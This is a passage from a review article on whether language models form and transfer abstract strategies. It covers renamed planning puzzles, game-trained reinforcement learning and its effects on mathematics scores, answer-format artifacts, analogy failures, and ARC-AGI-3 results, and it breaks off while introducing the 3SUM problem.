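Some models have scored well above QwQ's 35%. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, tested several models on 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems. Without outside tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 83.7%, OpenAI's o4-mini 81.0% and DeepSeek-R1 79.7%. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks reasoning training, solved 10.3%. R1's score is well above the 56% it reached with random English words in Obadinma and Zhu's test, so the same model's results depend heavily on the choice of words and prompt.

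These puzzles are also small. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used 360 much harder tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They later added Gemini 3.1 Pro to the comparison. In the renamed version of the tasks, random strings replace all the names.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
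|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The best of the three conventional planners solved 234 tasks in either wording. With the renamed wording, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer, although Gemini wrote much longer reasoning to achieve this.

Newer models plan better still. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each solved sliding puzzles in all 960 attempts without tools. The study did not rename the puzzles, so it doesn't measure how much the newest models still depend on familiar words.

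### Built during reasoning or ready in advance

A model that does well on a renamed puzzle may have built an abstraction from the rules, or it may have recognised a puzzle it already knew. QwQ plainly recognised the puzzle when the names were random strings. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it also did this, consistently identifying four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but never the other four.

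After renaming, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it identified (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it did not (134, down from 141). If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more tasks in the domains it did not identify. Explicit recognition therefore doesn't seem to be necessary, though a model might draw on a known puzzle without naming it in its reasoning.

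QwQ seems to work out what an action does in the puzzle at hand even when the action's name describes it well. In puzzles with ordinary names, the similarity between the model's representations and the cross-naming ones began near zero and rose as the model reasoned. If its abstract representation of "pick up" had been ready in advance, the ordinary words should have matched it from the start.

Once a model knows what the actions do, it still needs a plan, and it can use a strategy it already knows. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) rewrote the puzzles as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks, stacks or a table, to try to remove this advantage. Gemini 3 Pro still found the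 shortest possible plans for large puzzles. In one series it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks, whereas it had solved ordinary versions with more than 100.

The model used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. Bohnet and colleagues see this as evidence that the model simulates the plan step by step. But writing out a list of moves would also take a fixed number of tokens per move, and they accept that the model may be repeating a simple pattern. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model is simulating the plan or following a known strategy. A model may well do both, using the strategy to choose the next move and the written steps to keep track of where the blocks are.

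None of these tests uses a new problem structure. Blocksworld is decades old, and even the domains that Gemini did not identify come from a public competition. QwQ demonstrably attaches unfamiliar words to the roles of a familiar kind of puzzle. A harder test would use actions whose conditions and effects match no published domain, and check whether the representations still become similar across different sets of names and still affect the answer. The grid experiments come closer to this because the words were arranged arbitrarily. In those experiments, the models formed a representation of the new structure but could seldom use it.

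An abstraction built during reasoning is also temporary. QwQ's weights don't change as it reasons, so it has to work out what "attack" means again in the next puzzle.

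## Whether strategies learned in one setting improve performance in another

Training, unlike reasoning, changes a model's weights, so a strategy learned from one kind of problem could remain available for others. To test this, researchers train a model in one domain and test it in another that shares little vocabulary with the first. For example, they might train it on a card game and test it on competition mathematics. A higher score in the second domain shows that something the model learned transferred, but it may not have been a strategy.

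Most of these studies use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that scored well more likely. In the simplest version, an answer y to a problem s moves the weights in the direction

A ∇ log π(y | s), with A = R − b

Here π(y | s) is the probability that the model gives this answer, R is the answer's reward, and b is a baseline, the expected reward. If the advantage A is positive, training makes both the answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely. Nobody shows the model how to reason, so it keeps whatever ways of reasoning led to rewards above the baseline.

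### From Snake to visual mathematics

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board, and the model must pick the best and worst next moves. In the rotation game, the model receives two views of an object and must determine whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. The training included 36,000 examples of each game but no mathematics problems.

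| Test (% correct) | Before | Snake | Rotation | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

On visual mathematics, the model trained on both games scored slightly higher than MM-Eureka (50.1%), a version of the same model trained on mathematics problems. It led by 28.7 points on geometry, mainly because MM-Eureka scored 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests. The original model scored 45.6% on that test, and a drop that large may mean that the test couldn't parse MM-Eureka's answers.

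Training on Snake helped more with coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on the rotation game helped more with angles and lengths. A general change, such as a habit of writing longer answers, would not be expected to produce this pattern. The researchers also varied the Snake training to see what the gains depended on.

| Training on Snake | Visual mathematics | 3D blocks | Geometry |
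|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Full method | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| Board described only in text | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| No reasoning hints in the prompt | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

With random labels, the model still practised naming two moves in the required format, but nearly all the gains disappeared. The hints, written by GPT-4o, included mathematical advice, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. Without the hints, the gain on visual mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3, while most of the gain on 3D blocks remained. The evidence for transfer is therefore much stronger for counting and spatial questions than for mathematics in general.

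### Self-play on simplified poker

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained text models on tic-tac-toe, a bargaining game and Kuhn poker, a simple form of poker with three cards. A single model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. It receives a reward only at the end of each game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training compares this reward with a baseline, the running average of past rewards. Each game and role has its own baseline because, for example, moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage. Without these baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

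The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. The middle column shows scores after supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 games won by a larger model.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
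| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on poker alone raised the smallest model's benchmark average to 43.4. When the same model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its poker win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its benchmark average fell slightly, to 33.4. Liu and colleagues think a fixed opponent lets the model win by exploiting particular weaknesses, whereas an improving one forces it to reason.

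Training on games also seems to improve much the same abilities as training on mathematics. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 12 points, from 34.0 to 46.0. Games followed by mathematics gave 46.5, a gain of 12.5 points, and mathematics followed by games gave 47.9, a gain of 13.9. If the games taught something separate, the combined gain should have been closer to 22 points.

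To see what transferred, the researchers had GPT-4.1 look for patterns in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Liu and colleagues call the result for case analysis a near-perfect transfer. But these figures measure only how common each pattern was in each domain, and splitting a problem into cases is common in mathematics anyway. A better comparison would be with a model trained equally long on something that doesn't require case analysis.

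More structure also doesn't guarantee better answers. In one example, the model has to round three ages from the history of the universe to the nearest power of ten. Early in training it treats them together, and by the end it gives each its own neat section. Its final answers still include 20 minutes and 400,000 years, which aren't powers of ten, but the paper marks all the cases as correct.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks transferable

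SPIRAL rewards any reasoning that wins, including rules of thumb that are useless outside the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that could apply elsewhere. They had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in a sample of games and gave the other games in each batch the average rating. Each game receives two scores:

φ = 0.35 × abstraction + 0.35 × structure + 0.30 × principle

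ψ = 0.35 × deepening + 0.25 × adaptation + 0.40 × coherence

The three ratings in φ can be 0, 0.5 or 1. "King beats Queen" rates low on abstraction because it applies only to cards, while "enumerate the cases and compute the expected value" rates high. Structure means a reusable framework such as an if-then chain, and principle means an appeal to a general rule instead of experience. The ratings in ψ can be −1, 0 or 1, and measure whether the reasoning gets deeper over the turns, responds to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. The two scores then change SPIRAL's advantage:

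A′ = φA + 0.2ψ

If the first player usually wins and the baseline is 0.4, a win has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss has an advantage of −1.4. Reasoning rated 1, 1 and 0.5 has φ = 0.85. If that reasoning gets deeper and is coherent but doesn't adapt, ψ = 0.75. A win with this reasoning gives A′ = 0.66, but a win by card-specific rules with φ and ψ both zero doesn't change the weights.

A loss with the same abstract reasoning gives −1.04, while a loss with card-specific rules again has no effect. The first term therefore makes the model learn more from games with abstract reasoning, whether it won or lost them. It favours that reasoning only if the model wins with it more often than the baseline implies. Only ψ rewards a way of reasoning regardless of the result.

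Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games and also reran SPIRAL, which uses neither score.

| Test (% correct) | Untrained | SPIRAL | φ only | φ and ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| Minerva Math | 24.3 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 47.2 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
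| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

Adding ψ raised eight of nine scores, including three not shown here. Every run with ψ also used the abstraction score, φ, so the study can't show whether ψ works without it.

The largest improvements are on small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so doubling the score from 10% to 20% means solving three more. Reducing the weight of ψ from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered the score to 10.0%, but a weight of 0.01, which makes ψ almost irrelevant, gave 16.7%. Differences of two or three problems may therefore be due to chance.

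STRATAGEM's advantage over SPIRAL also depends on using the score from the rerun of SPIRAL. Across the eight benchmarks that both studies used, STRATAGEM averages 43.3 and the rerun averages 37.5, but Liu and colleagues had originally reported 44.5 for SPIRAL with the same starting model. Because the studies differed in hardware and scoring, the higher original score doesn't show that STRATAGEM is worse, but it weakens the case that rewarding abstraction improves transfer.

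The ratings seem sound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash largely agreed with GPT-4 on about 200 games. Five people also rated 50 samples of game reasoning from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced which sample. The average abstraction score rose from 2.48 for the untrained model to 3.24 for SPIRAL and 4.06 for STRATAGEM, and the average progression score rose from 2.32 to 3.08 and 4.18. Without ψ, STRATAGEM scored 3.82 for abstraction and 3.36 for progression. The reward produced the intended style in games, but the raters saw no mathematics solutions, so it's unclear whether the style carried over to mathematics.

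### Strong and weak transfer among a hundred tasks

*REASONING GYM* is a library of more than 100 programs that generate and check problems. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problems and test it on others.

Within a category, they held one task out of training. Accuracy on it rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% for algorithms, and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. The gains were small for cognition puzzles (40.3% to 42.3%) and games (0% to 3.3%), and with only 50 test problems in each of three runs, these could be chance. Results across categories varied more:

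| Tested on | Before | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Grid puzzles (ARC) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model made little progress on the games themselves. A strategy that barely helped in games seems unlikely to explain such a large gain in algebra. A more general change seems more likely, perhaps in formatting, because correct formatting earned a reward of 0.2 in these experiments. The model did slightly worse on the grid puzzles after training on either algebra or games.

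The researchers also trained two models on the library's mathematics tasks and tested them on outside benchmarks. On MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1. Both gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, which show the model how to present an answer, while the MATH prompts had none. Qwen may therefore have gained more on MATH because training taught it how to present answers, though MATH is also the harder test and had more room for improvement.

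### Formatting, length and checking

Benchmarks usually use a program to find the answer in a model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement from training on mathematics comes from making the answer easier to find. In one case, the original model wrote that the correct answer was "B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B inside a box command. A program that looked only for the box marked the first answer wrong and the second right. On 500 such science questions, the trained model's gain was 30.6 points when scored by this program and 9.8 points when scored by one that could read both forms.

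Across four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons that showed a clear gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. Accounting for answer format reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of it was due to format. This share was 77% when other language models read the answers instead. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowered the 82% to 75%. But in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, almost none of the gain was due to format. Format also had little effect on the gain on free-form mathematics problems, where the original models already boxed nearly all their answers.

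Lyu did not study game training, but games can teach the same habit. Feng and colleagues prompt the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box in both games and mathematics. A model that learns to do this in poker could score higher in mathematics without getting better at it.

SPIRAL's results suggest that some of the early learning was learning to give valid moves. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, fewer than a player that moved at random (24.5%). It also won only 0.2% of its games of Pig, a dice game it never trained on. After training on any one of the three training games, it won at least 97.6% of its Pig games. Tic-tac-toe has no dice or probabilities, so training on it probably helped at Pig mainly by teaching the model to give valid moves.

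Models already trained to follow instructions should benefit less from learning a format, and they did gain less. Self-play added 2.0 points to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.8 to Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Llama started at only 23.9, so it had plenty of room to improve. Rescoring SPIRAL's saved mathematics answers with a program that accepts any clear statement of the answer would show how much of the larger gains came from learning the format.

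During SPIRAL training, the model's reasoning per move shrank from 4,061 tokens to 1,609 after 128 steps, then rose to 2,032 by the end, so longer answers don't explain its gains in any simple way. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the versions of Snake training that transferred best also produced longer responses, so length could have contributed there. Finding out would require comparing models allowed the same number of tokens.

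More frequent checking is harder to rule out. The three main patterns GPT-4.1 identified in the SPIRAL study were case analysis, expected value and pattern recognition, so those counts would not show an increase in checking. STRATAGEM rewards later steps that build on earlier ones, which may also encourage checking. A habit of checking would be useful in many domains, but it is much less specific than a strategy such as comparing expected values.

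### When random rewards also help

Reinforcement learning can improve mathematics scores even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a similar difference between models when the rewards favoured wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved under incorrect rewards while Llama and OLMo did not.

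One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation because its training questions came from sources that Qwen's developers don't list. But the model could still remember the test questions even if the training questions were new. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards also helped Llama, though only on two of the tasks tested.

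Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated new arithmetic problems to avoid testing on memorised ones. They applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. The average gain was 0.5 points early in pretraining and 4.3 late in pretraining. It was 26.8 soon after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused data, but results at later points in that stage ranged from a loss to smaller gains.

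Training improved accuracy even when the problems made no sense. Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so training must have made it better at using something it already had. The researchers accept that this improvement may be only a more reliable way of producing answers.

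SPIRAL's results partly fit this pattern. The Qwen3 base models gained about ten points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained two. Octothinker, a Llama model with additional mid-training, gained eight. Game training may therefore work best on models that already have the relevant abilities and need only a little more training to use them.

Both game studies tried to rule out that random rewards would also produce gains. Random labels gave almost no improvement in Snake, and SPIRAL's training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. But in Mao and colleagues' experiment with the 26.8-point gain, only four of eight runs reached high accuracy, so a single failed run is weak evidence that random rewards don't help. Correct game rewards could also bring out an existing skill more reliably than random ones.

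Recovering a skill in this way can still count as transfer. Game training might help with selection, one of the four conditions for using a known strategy in a new situation, much as the experimenter's hint helped Gick and Holyoak's students. One test is to give the model without game training many attempts at each mathematics problem. If it eventually solves the same problems as the game-trained model, the training has made existing skills more dependable instead of adding new ones.

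### The same decision in poker and in a quiz

Comparing expected values is a good example of a strategy that can serve in both a game and a mathematics problem. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and the opponent bets. Folding loses the chip already put in, for a result of −1. Calling wins 2 if the opponent has the Jack and loses 2 if it is the King. If p is the probability that the opponent has the Jack, then

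EV(call) = 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

Calling is better than folding, which has a value of −1, when the probability p that a betting opponent holds the Jack is above 1/4. If the opponent always bets with the King and half the time with the Jack, then p = ½ / (1 + ½) = 1/3. Calling then has an expected value of −0.67, so the player should call.

A mathematics problem describes a quiz that gives 6 points for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 1.5 for a blank. A student has narrowed a question down to three equally likely options. Guessing earns 6 × 1/3 = 2 points on average, more than the 1.5 for a blank, so the student should guess. This is the same choice as in poker, because adding 2 to each poker result and multiplying the sum by 1.5 gives the quiz scores.

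| | Poker | Quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choice succeeds | 2 | 6 |
| Risky choice fails | −2 | 0 |
| Safe choice | −1 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected value of the risky choice | −0.67 | 2 |

A model can mention expected values in both settings without applying the strategy correctly. In Liu and colleagues' main example of this strategy in mathematics, the model must average an expression over all possible orderings of six numbers. It finds the average of a product by multiplying the separate averages, which is wrong because each number can appear only once. With just the numbers 1 and 3, for example, the product is always 3, but multiplying the averages gives 2 × 2 = 4. A count of solutions that mention expected values would still include this one.

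Researchers could test whether the model uses the same internal representation in both problems. They could first look for a direction in the model's activations that tracks the probability of success in poker, and check whether it also tracks that probability in the quiz. They could then copy the activation along this direction from a poker hand where p is 1/6 into the quiz. A guess would now seem to be worth only 1 point, so the model should leave the question blank, but it should still guess if a blank were worth 0.5 points. If the direction only made the model more cautious, it would push the model towards a blank in both versions. The repeat-or-switch experiment similarly replaced a representation of a strategy, but within one kind of prompt.

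This would show that the model uses the same representation of probability in both problems, but it might still compare the options in each through a separate mechanism. Researchers could find the components that make the comparison in poker, switch them off and see whether the model also fails at the quiz while still doing other arithmetic. To link the result to game training, they would repeat the test on the model before and after it learned poker. If the shared mechanism explains the improvement, switching it off should remove the gain on problems like the quiz but leave other gains, such as those in geometry, largely intact.

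Xie, Liu, Feng, Stojanovski and their colleagues base their claims about transfer on test scores and, in some cases, on the models' written reasoning, not on internal activations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* does investigate how reinforcement learning produces gains by activating memorised answers, but it doesn't examine whether models use the same strategy for a game and a mathematics problem.

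## Where transfer fails, and what unprecedented results show

When a model fails at an unfamiliar task, its score doesn't show why. The model may not have encoded the task's structure, or it may have encoded the structure without connecting it to a case it knows. It may also have chosen the wrong case because the details looked similar, or applied a familiar strategy that doesn't work in the new setting. The cause matters because a hint can help a model that didn't think of a strategy, as it helped Gick and Holyoak's students, but not one that never grasped the problem. Any account of these failures also has to fit the mathematical results of late 2026, when AI systems solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

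### Analogies that stop halfway

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked inside three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to find where analogies fail. The prompts had the form "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the model has to find a relation (author of) and apply it to a new item. The study kept only analogies for which the model could state the necessary facts when asked directly but couldn't give the answer without the first pair, so a wrong answer meant the model had failed at the analogy rather than lacked the knowledge.

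The researchers tested what the vector at a word encoded by copying it into another prompt that led the model to describe it. The vectors for items such as "Jane Austen" and "1984" usually contained facts about those items, whether the final answer was right or wrong. The relation was missing much more often when the answer was wrong, which suggests that many errors began when the model failed to encode it.

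The researchers then tried two ways to correct wrong answers about authors, composers and official languages. They replaced the first pair with one that had led to a right answer elsewhere. If the answer was still wrong, they copied the vector at the second item of the pair, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as".

| Model | Errors fixed in total | Fixed by a new first pair | Remaining errors fixed by patching |
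|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 61.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 35.6% | 30.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.8% | 32.3% | 25.9% |

The patch only moves information that the model has already computed. When it corrects an answer, the model had probably found the relation but not passed it on to the new item. Some of these corrections may be luck, because the figures come from the best combination of layers for each model, and disturbing a model that is wrong will sometimes produce a right answer. Lee and colleagues contrast the models with people, who, according to earlier work by Kubricht, Lu and Holyoak, mainly struggle to find the relation and then apply it easily. Lee and colleagues did not test people on the same items.

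They also gave chat models a story and two candidates to match it with. One candidate had the same underlying structure but few words in common with the original, and the other had similar nouns. To measure how well two stories line up inside the model, the researchers looked for pairs of tokens, one from each story, that are each other's closest match:

alignment = mutual best matches / tokens in the shorter story

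In one analogous pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". The original story lined up better with the analogous story when a model chose correctly, and with the distractor in most layers when it chose wrongly. These errors look like failures of selection, in which similar details outweighed shared structure.

A probe could also tell the two kinds of pair apart, with an average accuracy of 82.9% in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B. This is weaker evidence that the model represents the analogy. The analogous story always shared fewer words with the original, so a probe could do well just by detecting repeated nouns. Adding unrelated stories with equally few shared words would remove this shortcut.

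### Why related facts may not line up

A model can learn every fact an analogy depends on and still represent the two cases as unrelated. In the small transformers that Minegishi and colleagues trained, analogy emerged only after the models had memorised the facts and learned to chain them. Larger models didn't always do better. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned to match the two sets of entities, and those with 128 or 256 often did, but learning to do so became harder again at 512. The ability also failed to emerge when the data contained only 100 kinds of relation, probably because the models then had too little information to identify an entity by its role.

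The order in which a model learns facts can also affect transfer. Suppose a model learns that robins and finches both have feathers, and then that robins are birds. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Feature Resemblance* that a simplified transformer will infer that finches are birds, because it already represents robins and finches similarly. If it learns that finches have feathers and robins are birds, and only later that robins have feathers, it can learn all three facts and still fail to infer that finches are birds.

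This result follows partly from the proof's assumption that the later stage of training can't change the layers that bring the two representations together. However, experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters broadly agreed with the theory. Learning everything at once also worked, which is closer to ordinary pretraining. The order of learning may matter more when developers add new facts to a finished model.

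### A new room with the same structure

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise a known structure in new surroundings. They used a virtual escape room with seven levers and a door. On each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door. In one version, a single lever unlocks three others, any of which releases the door. In the other, any of three levers unlocks the same fourth lever. The player has 30 attempts to find all three solutions in either version.

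The researchers described the room in text to four models and compared them with 80 people from a 2018 study. They then gave the models the solutions to an earlier room with the same structure but different lever positions. The table shows the average number of attempts.

| Player | Without an earlier room | With an earlier room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +10.5% |
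| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −17.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10.5% |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically significant. People found their first solution after 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0 when they had experience of an earlier room, but no model found its first solution significantly sooner. Gemini found the second solution after 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3, and DeepSeek after 5.6 instead of 7.5. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models can't use a known structure until they have tied it to particular objects in the new environment, which they call a fundamental limitation.

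This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The people had practised with the levers in the earlier room, while the models had only read its solutions. Gemini also couldn't have improved much, because without help it already found its first solution after 4.8 attempts, about as fast as people with experience. A player who knows that one lever unlocks three others still has to find out which one it is. Once Gemini had found that lever, it needed almost the minimum number of attempts for the next solution.

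GPT-5.2 failed more clearly, since it had the solutions in its prompt and gained nothing from them. It found all three solutions in every room where one lever unlocked three, but in only two-thirds of the rooms where three levers unlocked one. Claude did better on the second kind, while people succeeded 65% of the time on both. The two kinds are mirror images, so how well the models handle the structure seems to depend on its direction.

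### Predicting orbits without the law of motion

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a structure it can use elsewhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. In systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Kepler could also predict orbits from geometric patterns, but Newton's law of gravitation explains them and applies to many other problems:

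F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To see whether the model had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further to predict forces. It did poorly on our solar system after seeing 1% of the true forces. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 other systems and used a program to find a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. The program found the correct law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

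The comparison model had an advantage, though. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass when its star is far heavier, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The transformer was given only positions, so it may have lacked information it needed. This missing information can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions. The differences between the formulas may mean less than they seem to, since a program that searches for formulas can fit poor predictions in many arbitrary ways.

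Vafa and colleagues have a more general test of a model's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data allow several. They give each state of a system an arbitrary label, train the model on a few examples and compare its predictions for other inputs:

R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that bases its predictions on the states should score highly on both. For the board game Othello, the state is the position of all the pieces. A transformer trained on records of games scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D, no better than one without that training (0.71 and 0.84). Yet its top-ranked moves were legal about 90% of the time. When the researchers had a model reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, so it had learned little beyond what its training task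 required.

These tests examine predictions, so they can't show whether the models never encoded the state or encoded it but didn't use it. Vafa and colleagues point out that a network with Newton's laws of motion built in had recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, so the network's design matters. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed. A language model trained on text about Newton's laws has to recognise where the law of gravitation applies rather than discover it.

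### Games without instructions

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that test how well AI systems learn in an unfamiliar environment. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no language and require no knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects and counting. People can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

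GPT-6 Astra then scored as high as 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The result depended on what information the model could carry forward. The standard set-up kept only the notes the model wrote, while the other kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | With its own notes | With earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
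| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model, so many of its failures with notes alone happened because it lost what it had worked out, not because it couldn't work it out. This fits the experiments with renamed planning puzzles, where a model builds an abstraction during reasoning and has to keep it available while it plans.

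Astra also learned from little experience. When it ran at maximum effort and kept its earlier reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote notes about the games in its own shorthand. One plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. These results are evidence against reading the escape-room study broadly, as showing that models are inefficient in new environments. They don't contradict the study's narrower finding, because ARC Prize didn't compare Astra's play with and without experience of a similar game.

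In another test, Astra could run its own programs, and it wrote simulators, search algorithms and planners for particular games. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and the guards' patrols. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Tycho that works similarly. Tycho can have a simulator of the game built, test it against what has happened so far and use it to plan. It scored 100% on the public demonstration games.

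These cases make the distinction between explicit simulation and learned patterns less sharp. Writing a search program is a familiar strategy, and a model that has learned this strategy can use it to simulate a situation that is new to it. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. The public games also show developers what to train for, so a high score doesn't measure how new the hidden games were to the model.

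### An algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths

A new mathematical result is better evidence of novelty, because experts know what came before it. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest path between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. After decades of small improvements, many computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

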